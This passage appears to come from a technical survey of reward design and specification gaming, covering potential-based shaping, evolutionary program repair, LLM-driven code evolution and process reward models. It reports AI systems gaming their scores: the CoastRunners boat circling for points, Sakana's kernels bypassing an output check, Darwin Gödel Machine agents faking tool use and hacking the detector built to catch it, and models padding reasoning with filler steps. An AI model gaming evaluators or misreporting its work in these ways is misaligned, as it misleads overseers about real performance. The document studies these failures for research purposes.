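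Andre and Teller also evolved a simulated football team, described in *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999), using a fitness function that rewarded contact with the ball more safely. The function ranked several achievements and weighted each more heavily than all the lesser ones combined. Getting closer to the ball was worth about a thousandth of a point, kicking it up to a hundredth, and keeping it out of the team's own half up to a tenth. A goal was worth a whole point, and a win was worth 20 points more than a draw. A player that kicked the ball throughout the match could not earn more than the maximum for kicking, so it gained nothing by vibrating. Bérczi's graph score used the same principle.

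These small terms mattered only while teams were equal on the larger ones, so they had almost no influence once a team could score goals. Andre and Teller also made the opposition harder in stages. A team first had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds, then against players who stood still and kicked any ball that came near, and then against the 1997 champions. Only teams that scored against the champions went on to play one another.

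At the 1998 RoboCup, a competition for football-playing programs and robots, the evolved team won one match, lost one and drew one, finishing in the middle of the rankings. It drew with a stronger team by using an offside trap that had evolved in matches against the 1997 champions. Handwritten code contributed to these results along with the fitness score. Evolving players were very slow to learn to run to the ball and kick it, so Andre and Teller gave the first teams simple routines for both, which evolution could then alter.

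### The boat race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the points would reflect how well a player raced, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

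The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20% higher than human players'. A designer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the agent raced better than people.

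Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward to help their agent learn to ride the bicycle, whereas OpenAI used the game's own score and gave no separate reward for finishing. Clark and Amodei suggest letting the agent imitate human players, having people rate its attempts, or training it on many racing games so that it might infer that finishing matters. They think a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the boat's circling, but they report no test of this.

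### A reward that a loop cannot collect

Ng, Harada and Russell asked which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its best policy. Their answer gives every state s a fixed score Φ(s), called its potential. Each move from a state s to a state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If γ is 1, this is the change in potential, so the agent earns points for moving to a state with higher potential and loses the same number when it moves back.

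Klassen illustrates this with a small bicycle problem. The bicycle can be in any of four positions in a row, with the goal after the fourth. Every move between positions loses 1 point, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. Later rewards are not discounted. Suppose a designer adds 3 points for every forward move between positions. A forward move then earns 2 points and a backward move loses 1, so going forwards and back again earns 1 point each time.

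The potential-based version assigns the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 0. A move forwards still earns 2 points, but a move back now loses 4. The table shows the total for a bicycle that starts in the first position and goes forwards and back some number of times before riding to the goal.

| Times forwards and back first | Original reward | Plus 3 for each move forwards | Plus change in potential |
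|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| 1 | 95 | 107 | 95 |
| 10 | 77 | 116 | 77 |
| 100 | −103 | 206 | −103 |

With the simple bonus, the bicycle scores highest by going back and forth forever. With the potential, every total is the same as under the original reward. The agent still gets 2 points for each move in the right direction, but it loses the accumulated 9 points when it enters the goal.

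The totals match because the potentials cancel. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of each state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of γ, so the two terms cancel. If the last state has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the sum approaches the same value because γᵀ shrinks towards zero.

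With a discount, the extra rewards from a loop on its own need not add up to zero. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the bicycle starts in the second position, where the potential is 3. Going forwards once and back again earns 2.4 − 2.97 = −0.57. Riding to the goal from the second position earns −3 in extra rewards, but the detour delays this by two steps, so it counts for only 0.81 × −3 = −2.43. The total is −3 with or without the detour. Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps around a loop can earn positive rewards, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

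Shaping changes the return of every policy that starts in the same state by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. If Q(s, a) is the highest return the agent can get after taking action a in state s, shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, so the best action in each state stays the same. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of extra reward for moving between states will change the best policy in some task, though it may be harmless in others. To use one safely, a designer needs to know more about how the task's states and rewards work.

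### The football robot and the boat again

The football robot would have gained nothing by vibrating if its reward had been based on changes in a potential Φ. If Φ is 1 while the robot touches the ball and 0 otherwise, then without a discount the robot gains 1 point when it touches the ball and loses 1 when it lets go, so the points cancel.

The theorem is harder to apply to the boat race. Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind (2020), treat the game's targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from finishing the race to circling because it was not potential-based. This usefully describes what the designers intended, but the theorem preserves whichever policy is best under the existing reward. If that reward is the game's score, adding a potential for progress along the course leaves circling in the lagoon as attractive as before. OpenAI would first have had to replace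 the score with a reward for finishing.

With that reward in place, a potential could have paid for passing points on the course. Klassen describes a test by Ng, Harada and Russell in which an agent on a grid had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal. The potential was

Φ(s) = −(5 − n − 0.5)/5 × t,

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed for the task. If t is 50, for instance, each flag raises the potential by 10. The state has to include the number of flags collected, or the agent would have no way to tell whether it should be heading for the second or the third. The boat's targets reappeared after each hit, whereas n can only go up. Ng, Harada and Russell report that potentials based on distance or subgoals substantially shortened learning.

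### How an episode must end

The cancellation leaves the potential of the last state, γᵀΦ(s_T), which can change the best policy if some endings have a higher potential than others. Suppose the goal in the small bicycle problem is worth only 5 points, so reaching it earns 2 points in total. The bicycle can also fall over in the fourth position, which ends the episode with a total of −3. If the designer forgets to reset the potential after a fall, the bicycle keeps 9 points and finishes with 6, so falling over just short of the goal becomes the better policy. Designers usually avoid this by setting the potential of every final state to zero, a remedy Marek Grześ analysed in 2017.

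Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the same applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. The agent would normally lose its accumulated potential on later steps. If the episode ends before then, the agent keeps the points it got for getting close.

The potential must also stay fixed during training, unless each step subtracts the old potential of the state the agent leaves and adds the new potential of the state it enters. The next step then subtracts that same new value, so the terms still cancel. Many learning programs store past steps and train on them again later. Bahrpeyma warns that updating only the potential of the state entered breaks the cancellation. Updating both potentials avoids this, but then the agent's reward keeps changing as it learns.

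### What the theorem means for an evolutionary score

An evolutionary search usually gives each candidate a single score at the end of its run. With no discount, the shaping rewards in a run add up to

Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If Φ is a creature's position, this is its net displacement, and taking absolute values breaks the cancellation, as in the worked example.

But net displacement includes the potential of the last state, which the theorem usually sets to zero. If a designer follows the theorem strictly, a creature that travels 20 units earns 20 points along the way and loses them all on the last step, so it ends with the same shaping total as one that never moved. Every candidate with the same start gets the same total from shaping. Shaping therefore can't mislead or guide the search, and any plateau in the original score remains.

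A reinforcement learning agent can still benefit from the points, because many learning algorithms adjust the agent after each step, before the points cancel. An evolutionary search could in principle use them too if it scored parts of a run separately, much as Boldi and colleagues did in the maze.

A designer who scores only whole runs has to keep the final potential and give up the theorem's guarantee. If all candidates start from the same state, the score is then effectively

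original score + Φ(last state),

and it is safe under a different condition. The candidates that do best on the original score must also finish in states with the highest potential. The waypoints in the maze and Bérczi's partial credit both met this condition. Even then, the potential can create local optima on the way, as the distance to the exit did in the maze.

The starting state also matters when bodies evolve along with their controllers. Taylor and Massey's folded creatures began with a low potential and gained points just by unfolding.

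### When shaping speeds up learning

The theorem guarantees that shaping won't change which behaviour is best, but not that the agent will learn faster. It also doesn't specify which potential to use, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes. In theory, the ideal potential Φ is the highest return the agent can get from each state. With this Φ, the best action in every state has a shaped value of zero and all worse actions have negative values, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. But a designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task, so in practice Φ is a rough estimate.

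An older result shows that potential-based shaping can do no more than good first guesses would. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table that estimates the return from each action in each state, and updates each estimate when it tries that action in that state. In 2003, Eric Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based shaping behaves exactly like an unshaped agent whose table starts with Φ added to its entries, as long as both choose actions by comparing the entries for a state.

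The table's starting values therefore matter too. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites earlier work on agents that usually take the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. These agents' learning speed depended on how optimistic the starting values were compared with the potential, and shaping had no direct effect on it.

Müller and Kudenko work out why. The first time an agent tries an action in a new part of the table, its estimate goes up only if

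shaped reward > (1 − γ) × starting value.

If the starting values are too high, even good moves lower the estimate, so the agent tries every alternative before it returns to the right one. If they are too low, even bad moves raise the estimate, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it tried first.

They tested this on a 25-by-25 grid, with the ideal potential and a reward only at the goal. Agents whose value tables started at 1 or −1 still had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly but took much longer to behave consistently, because untried actions looked as good as the best ones. Changing the starting value by 0.01 removed this delay.

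Starting values are hard to control when a neural network replaces the table, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the final ones adds a constant b to the reward at each step that doesn't end the episode. The shift can then cancel the mismatch if

b = (1 − γ) × starting value − ordinary reward per step.

One experiment combined three starting values with different shifts on a grid with a reward only at the goal. For each starting value, only the matching shift led to the best route within 250,000 steps.

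The second version of the task gave −1 per step, and the method itself caused some agents to stall. The matching shift was again the only one that clearly helped, but each run either succeeded very quickly or failed completely. With γ at 0.95 and a starting value of 0, b is 1, and the shift lowers every non-final potential by 20. Final states stay at zero, so an agent gains 20 extra points whenever an episode ends, even if it ends by running out of time. Some agents kept moving back and forth around the place where an earlier episode had timed out. The theorem guarantees that going to the goal was still the best policy, and with unlimited training the agents should have found it, but the theorem doesn't cover how they behave before then.

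Müller and Kudenko also show how a sensible potential can discourage progress. Suppose the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the 48 steps from one corner of the 25-by-25 grid to the other, and γ is 0.95. The first step towards the goal earns a positive shaping reward, but later steps earn less because the discount takes 5% off a growing potential. The 20th step earns nothing, and every later step earns a negative reward even though it leads towards the goal. A potential that grows exponentially avoids this because each step raises it by more than the last.

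They tested the shift with neural networks on two standard control tasks. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. It earns 1 point per step, and its potential is higher the straighter the pole stands. Agents with shaping learned a better policy faster than agents without it when the shift was zero or below, but they performed about as badly as possible when the shift was above zero.

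In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to get out of a valley by driving back and forth to build up momentum. The potential was the car's speed, which is an imperfect guide because the car must slow down each time it turns round. A direct reward for speed could have kept the car rocking in the valley indefinitely, but with a potential the car loses the points it gained when it slows. Agents solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and did best with 1, which cancels the task's reward of −1 per step. The results are averages over ten training runs for each setting.

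The benefits of potential-based shaping can be small on harder tasks. When researchers compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot, it barely sped up learning. But it was much less sensitive to the size of the rewards, which would save a designer some trial and error in choosing weights.

Rewards for novelty help agents explore, much as novelty search did in the mazes, but they can also change the best policy because they are not naturally potential-based. Bahrpeyma reviews methods by Forbes and colleagues that correct for this. One subtracts every novelty bonus before the episode ends, so the bonuses add up to zero. In simple grid tasks with rare rewards, agents with uncorrected bonuses settled on worse policies. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rewards very far apart, the earlier corrections did no better than exploring without a bonus. A method from 2025 kept the bonuses'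 benefit by adjusting each one so that it can't make an action look best when the agent's estimates for the real task rank it lower. Its protection therefore depends partly on how good those estimates are.

### Rewards written by language models

Designers can now have a language model write the reward code. The systems Bahrpeyma describes train an agent with this code, then have the model revise it based on the results. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises this process as a tree search. *Habitats*, which produced the jumping cheetah-like body, evolves its reward programs.

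The theorem doesn't automatically protect these systems, because it covers rewards added to the task's own reward, and a generated program often replaces that reward altogether. Bahrpeyma points out that a replacement needs a separate proof that it preserves the goal. Without that proof, the only safeguard is how the system evaluates the trained agents. A system that scored the boat by its points would have kept any reward code that trained the boat to circle.

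It is safer to let the model supply only the potential. Bahrpeyma cites 2026 work by Müller and Kudenko in which models trained on images and text judge which of the agent's recorded attempts look better, and these judgements are used to update a potential. If the system follows the rules for final states and for potentials that change over time, a poor judgement can slow the agent or send it exploring in the wrong place, but it can't make circling the best policy.

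## Programs evolved to pass tests

Programmers test a program by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results, usually against known right answers. A search that evolves programs can use the number of tests each candidate passes as its fitness function. A correct program passes every test and so gets the top score, but a wrong program may get it too. The count also often does little to guide the search towards any program that gets the top score.

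### How GenProg repairs a program

Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *GenProg*, describe the best-known system for repairing programs by evolution. GenProg takes a program with a bug, a test that fails because of the bug, and a few tests that the program already passes. It then works as follows:

1. It runs the tests and records which statements each one uses. Statements that only the failing test uses are the most likely to change later.
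2. It makes 40 variants of the program by deleting statements, swapping them, or inserting copies of statements from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It compiles each variant, runs the tests and calculates a score.
4. It keeps the better variants, crosses them in pairs and mutates them again, for up to ten generations.
5. It stops when a variant passes every test, then removes any changes that the tests don't need.

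GenProg never writes new code. Le Goues and colleagues assume that a program with a mistake in one place often handles a similar situation correctly in another. Their fitness function was

score = (tests passed before and still passed) + 10 × (failing tests now passed).

On 16 programs with real bugs, 77% of trials produced a patch, in about six minutes on average. The success rate for individual programs ranged from 7% to 100%.

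One of the programs was a web server that crashed when a request gave a negative length. Suppose the failing test, worth 10 points, only checks that the server is still running after such a request, while six other tests, worth one point each, request pages. The original server scores 6, a variant that ignores every request scores 10 because it never crashes, and a proper repair scores 16. The search would then favour the variant, which serves no pages, over the original, which only crashes occasionally. Le Goues and colleagues avoided this by having the failing test request an ordinary page after the bad request. The variant then scores 0, and GenProg discards it.

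### Full marks for the wrong program

Lehman and colleagues describe a trial of GenProg on a faulty sorting program, in which the tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, and the search produced programs that slept forever. In a third case, programs that were plainly still broken suddenly got perfect scores. The files with the target outputs were gone, and without them the scoring code gave every candidate full marks.

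A correct sorting program would have got the same full marks as the one that returned an empty list. GenProg stops at the first program that passes every test, and a program that returns an empty list is presumably much easier to find than a working sort. A longer search would not help, because nothing in the score favours the correct program.

The researchers eventually got better programs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours. For the sorting program, changing the fitness function is safer, because a rule against empty lists would still allow a program that always returns a single number. A test that compares the output with the full sorted list rules out both kinds of output.

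### Too few scores to guide the search

Counting passed tests causes a second problem even when the tests are good. In the web server example, any variant that still fails the crash test scores 6 or less, however close it is to a repair. Selection can remove variants that break something else, but it can't favour those that are closer to fixing the bug.

*Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (Ding, 2020) describes the resulting fitness landscape as having "large, flat plateaus". *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) argues that evolution can then become little better than random search.

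*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) compared GenProg with a random-search tool, TrpAutoRepair, on 778 faulty programs that students had written for a course. GenProg found a patch for 59.9% of the programs and random search for 57.1%, but a single run of random search was more likely to succeed (31.1% against 25.9%). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the tools also differ in other ways, such as TrpAutoRepair's limit of one edit per patch.

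A more detailed score can shrink the plateau. *Social Diversity for ATL Repair* (Varaminybahnemiry, Galasso and Sahraoui, 2022) is about repairing programs that convert one kind of diagram into another, such as a diagram of a program's parts into a database layout. In its main example, the faulty program's output differs from the correct output in three places, and the repair takes three edits. The table compares a score that counts tests with one that counts these differences.

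| Edits made | Tests passed, out of 1 | Differences left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| First only | 0 | 3 |
| Third only | 0 | 2 |
| First and second | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

Counting passed tests gives the first four rows the same score. Counting differences rewards the third edit on its own, and the first and second together. It can't reward the first edit alone, because that edit doesn't change the output without the second.

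### Programs that pass the unusual tests

A population can also fill up with programs that pass only the easy tests. Suppose there are nine easy tests and one hard one. A program that passes only the easy tests scores 9, and one that passes only the hard test scores 1. Selection soon removes the second program, along with its code for passing the hard test.

An earlier method by Varaminybahnemiry and colleagues had trouble with programs that needed three or more edits. They then rewarded short patches and gave extra credit to patches that correct differences few other patches correct, much like the shared credit in the majority task. On 71 faulty programs with up to five errors each, the search found better patches, and found them sooner, with the extra credit.

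Lexicase selection, which Boldi and colleagues used in the maze, was designed for this kind of problem. It lets a program become a parent if it does unusually well on a few tests. *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector, 2019) describes a run in which one parent produced 45 correct programs in a single generation. That parent's total error was in the worst quarter of its generation, and its own parent had been nearly the worst of all.

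The usual alternative to lexicase selection is tournament selection, which picks a few programs at random and breeds from the one with the lowest total error. With seven programs in each tournament, the winner comes from the worse half of the population with probability (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%. In Helmuth and colleagues' experiments, ties raised this to 3.3%, while lexicase selection chose programs from the worse half 7.9% of the time. To test whether these choices mattered, Helmuth and colleagues removed the programs with the worst total error before choosing parents. Lexicase selection then solved fewer problems and kept less variety in the population, so the specialists with high total error had been useful.

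Some newer repair systems also record which tests a program passes. *EvolRepair*, the system in *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair* (2026), uses a language model to write patches and scores them by the share of tests passed, but it also keeps the list of passed tests. The list is more detailed than the share, since ten tests have 1,024 possible lists but only 11 possible shares.

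Variety helps a search reach the top score, but it doesn't change which programs get that score. Ding compared GenProg with a version that favours patches with unusual behaviour, then ran the finished patches on tests that neither version had used. About half of each version's patches were correct, 12 of 25 for GenProg and 13 of 26 for the other. For most of the four bugs, nearly all the patches were right or nearly all were wrong, which suggests that the quality of the tests mattered more than the search method. The sample was small, and the programs were short student exercises.

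### Patches that pass and are still wrong

A later GenProg study reported patches for 55 of 105 bugs. When Qi and colleagues checked them, they found correct patches for only two. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the patches gave the right output even on the inputs GenProg used to test them. Some of the tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error.

Of the 110 patches that did give the right output on those inputs, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Deletion is an easy way to score well because removing code that only the failing test exercises doesn't lower the score. Qi and colleagues built a tool, Kali, that only removes functionality. It found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

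Le Goues and colleagues had viewed this kind of repair more favourably. One of their patches stopped an attack on PHP, a language for web applications, by disabling the replacement of single characters in text. They argued that switching off a feature is often a legitimate response to a security hole, but conceded that it could do harm elsewhere. Qi and colleagues found that such deletions also removed features people wanted and opened new security holes. A developer who needs an emergency fix might accept the PHP patch, but its score would be the same whether or not the fix was urgent.

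When Qi and colleagues gave GenProg better tests, which exposed the faults in its earlier patches, it produced no patches. The better tests kept wrong patches from ranking highest but didn't make correct ones easier to find. GenProg may have been unable to build a correct patch for most of these bugs, since it can only rearrange code already in the program. Another system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have built only three of those patches.

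Smith and colleagues measured how wrong the passing patches were. Each student exercise had two separate test sets, one for making the patch and one for judging it. The median GenProg patch passed every test in the first set and 75% in the second. If a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was about as likely to break something as to fix it. Larger test sets led to better patches, and instructor-written tests worked better than automatically generated ones. The students' own repairs had the same weakness, and the tools' patches were no worse.

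Generated tests can still help reject bad patches. Opad, a system by Yang and colleagues (2017), runs each patch on many new inputs and looks for crashes and memory errors, which are faults whatever the correct output is. It rejected 321 (about 75%) of 427 incorrect patches that had passed the original tests. The rest presumably gave wrong answers without crashing, and catching those requires knowing the right answers.

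### Letting a language model propose the changes

GenProg's mutations are blind, and most of them damage the program. A language model can write new code that suits the task, so a search that uses one can reach more correct programs, but also more programs that pass the tests without doing the task.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, the system behind the mathematical results mentioned earlier. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of its users, the user supplies a written description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. Language models then write altered versions of earlier programs, and the evaluator scores them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database, which keeps separate populations or the best program of each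 kind, as MAP-Elites did in the maze.

The goal of the encryption project was faster code, but a program that does no work runs faster than any program that does. Speed is therefore a usable score only among programs that have already passed a check for correct output.

Even with a language model, the user still has to design the score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

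Several open-source systems now use the same loop, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve, which Georgiev and colleagues mention. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a later system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with equal budgets. These comparisons show that the newer systems are good at raising scores, but how useful the resulting programs are depends on the evaluators.

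### Two scores that rose for the wrong reason

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolution to write kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. It scored each kernel by speed if the kernel's output matched a reference program's. Sakana claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

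Within days, outside users found that some of the record-setting kernels did not work properly, and one user measured a slowdown where Sakana had claimed a large gain. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels bypass the check on their output. The company said it had strengthened the evaluation and would revise its paper.

The flaw was in the check, but the speed score made it much more damaging. A kernel that skips the work will usually run faster than any that does it, so even if only a few of these kernels pass the check, they are likely to rank at the top. The top results in such a search therefore need checking by hand the most.

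The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit software. Each agent can rewrite its own code to produce a new agent, and an archive keeps many different agents as possible parents. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

In a separate experiment, its developers tried to stop agents from pretending to have used a tool. For example, an agent might report test results without running any tests. They scored each agent with code that searched its logs for signs of this. One agent scored 1.67 and did reduce the problem. Another scored highly without solving it, which the developers discovered by looking at what the agent had changed. They call this "objective hacking". It happened even though they had hidden the checking code from the agents during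 self-modification, and it happened more often when they left the code visible.

An agent's own score is also an imperfect guide to its value as a parent, as Helmuth and colleagues' low-scoring programs showed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) analyses a model in which AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each line receives. A system's long-run success in this model depends on the fitness of its descendants. Average fitness need not rise, but Harris proves that it approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of producing a line of copies of itself. If capability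 and deceiving evaluators contribute additively to a system's fitness, selection favours both.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria instead of human judgement. That would remove the advantage of persuading a judge. But wrong programs scored well on both GenProg's tests and Sakana's timings, which were objective.

### Hidden tests and staged evaluation

Hidden tests, which the search never uses, show how far the visible score can be trusted. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured this for language models on 449 problems from SWE-bench. One system wrote a patch for each problem and another wrote a test for the bug. If the patch did not pass, a language model could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. The table shows how many patches passed the visible test but failed the hidden ones.

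| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the visible test at first | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Passed the visible test after revisions | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed hidden tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

With Claude, the revisions added 22 apparent successes, of which 14 failed the hidden tests. After accounting for patches that were already correct and others that the revisions broke, Ahmed and colleagues put the real gain at four problems. When they concealed the visible test from the model during revision, 13 of its 18 apparent successes still failed the hidden tests.

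Some of these failures come from bad tests rather than from patches that fit a good test too closely. The test-writing system produces a valid test for only about 63% of problems, so a patch could pass a test that misdescribed the bug. When Ahmed and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests for the bug as the visible ones, only 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's failed the remaining hidden tests. Those hidden tests were easier to pass because they checked only that existing features still worked. Both models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

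Overall, patches made with the visible tests improved performance on the hidden tests. This was a better result than Smith and colleagues got with GenProg ten years earlier, though on different programs.

Hidden tests become less reliable each time a designer uses them to choose a program. If 20 wrong programs each have an independent 10% chance of passing, and the designer keeps any that pass, the chance of keeping at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The hidden tests are then part of the fitness function, and the designer needs a fresh set to judge the chosen program.

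Staged evaluation saves computing time by running a few tests first and the rest only on programs that do well. AlphaEvolve lets users set up stages of increasingly difficult tests. TrpAutoRepair runs the most informative tests first and stops at the first failure. It needed less computation than GenProg, but its median patch also passed 75% of the held-out tests. Stages can reject wrong programs sooner, but a program that passes every stage can still be wrong. They can also discard a program that fails the early tests but would have passed the hard ones, just as Taylor and Massey's shortened trials could discard slow swimmers.

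### Proofs in place of tests

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. A search can use one to reject any program that lacks a valid proof that it meets a stated condition for every possible input. Ten tests cover only ten of the 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) possible inputs to a function of two 32-bit numbers. A proof covers all of them, so a program can no longer succeed by being correct only on the tested inputs.

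The designer still has to choose the condition. If it requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the checker will correctly accept the proof. The condition must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. If the proof covers only the outputs a program produces, the condition must also require the program to finish, because a program that sleeps forever never produces a wrong output.

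The table shows how five sorting programs do against these three requirements, and how they score on ten tests. The tests use unsorted lists that don't include the rare input, and compare the whole output with the right answer.

| Program | Always finishes | Any output is in order | Any output has the same numbers | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | yes | yes | no | 0 |
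| Returns the input unchanged | yes | no | yes | 0 |
| Sleeps forever | no | yes | yes | 0 |
| Sorts, but gets the order wrong on one rare input | yes | no | yes | 10 |
| Sorts correctly | yes | yes | yes | 10 |

The proofs distinguish the correct program from the rest, but they can't guide a search towards it. The first four programs each meet two of the three requirements, so the one that almost works scores no better than the one that sleeps. The last two programs score higher than the others on the tests, but the tests don't distinguish between them. A search can therefore use the tests for guidance and require a proof before accepting a program.

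Few programs come with a condition precise enough to prove. In 2014, Smith and colleagues found that only 43 of the 4,685 Python-related packages in Debian, a large collection of free software, depended on the most popular library for stating such conditions. A language model can now draft the missing conditions, but if it can also revise them, it may make a condition easier to meet instead of improving the program. Ahmed and colleagues' experiment allowed something similar, because the model could change the patch, the test or both. Of Claude's 22 apparent successes, 18 changed only the patch, three changed only the test and one changed both. Someone who knows what the program is for therefore has to approve the condition, and the search must not be able to alter it afterwards.

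## Language models rewarded for each reasoning step

Language models usually solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning in steps before they answer. A trainer can reward only the final answer, which only requires comparing it with the known one. An answer that is nearly right then earns no credit, just as a program that is nearly right earns none from a test. Alternatively, a second model, called a process reward model, can score each step, usually for whether the reasoning is correct so far.

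Step scores are most attractive when correct answers are rare. In a common training method, a model tries each problem several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and each has a 1% chance of success, all 16 fail about 85% of the time. Every attempt then has the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem, just as evolutionary search gets no guidance on a fitness plateau. Step scores can still separate promising failures from hopeless ones. They can also show where a solution went wrong, whereas a final-answer reward discourages every step of a failed solution, including the correct ones.

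A process reward model scores each reasoning step, and training it requires examples of good and bad steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on language models that carry out long tasks, describes the best-known comparison, in which Lightman and colleagues found that judging each step worked significantly better than judging only the answer. This required 800,000 human judgements of single steps. Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose among finished solutions. Using them as a training reward is riskier, because the language model then learns to write whatever scores well.

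### How adding up step scores pays for padding

Suppose a process reward model scores each step from 0 to 1, and the total reward is the sum of these scores plus 5 points for a correct final answer. Here are three solutions to the same problem:

- The short correct solution has four steps that score 0.9 each, so it earns 3.6 + 5 = 8.6.
- The short wrong solution has two steps that score 0.9 and two that score 0.4, so it earns 2.6.
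- The padded wrong solution has the same four steps, followed by 40 filler steps such as "Step done" that score 0.2 each. It earns 2.6 + 8 = 10.6.

The padded wrong solution gets the higher total reward even though the process reward model scores filler much lower than real reasoning. Any score above zero adds to the total, so 25 filler steps add as much reward as a correct answer. A solution that was both correct and padded would score even higher, but adding filler is much easier to learn than solving harder problems.

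Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw this happen with the same weights of 1 and 5. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training on final answers alone raised its accuracy from 24.9% to 30.6%. With step scores added, accuracy had fallen to 11.2% after the first pass through the training problems, and it fell further after that.

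The model had learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, some of them a single word or an emoji. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored 0.98 and 0.93. It then wrote a long run of filler steps that each scored between 0.1 and 0.2, bringing the total reward to 146.

Empty steps probably score highly because of how Gao and colleagues labelled the training examples. They had another model try to finish each partial solution eight times, and counted the latest step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A step containing only "Understand pattern" leaves the problem as solvable as before, so it is also counted as correct.

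The obvious fixes can also be exploited. Gao and colleagues took a correct solution, padded it in several ways and compared the rewards. With a fixed penalty for each step, some kinds of padding still increased the reward, because repeating a step raises the total whenever its score exceeds the penalty. Dividing the total by the number of steps removes the reward for length, but repeating a high-scoring last sentence then raises the average.

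### Three repairs

Gao and colleagues proposed two other repairs. The first caps the step scores. The designer picks a threshold, and each step earns

the smaller of (score − threshold) and 0.

Good steps earn nothing and poor ones lose points, so no amount of filler can raise the total.

The second repair rewards only the change between steps. Each step earns its own score minus the score of the next one. The next-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step earns nothing because the final-answer reward already covers it. With four steps that score s₁ to s₄, the total is

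(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + s₃ = s₁.

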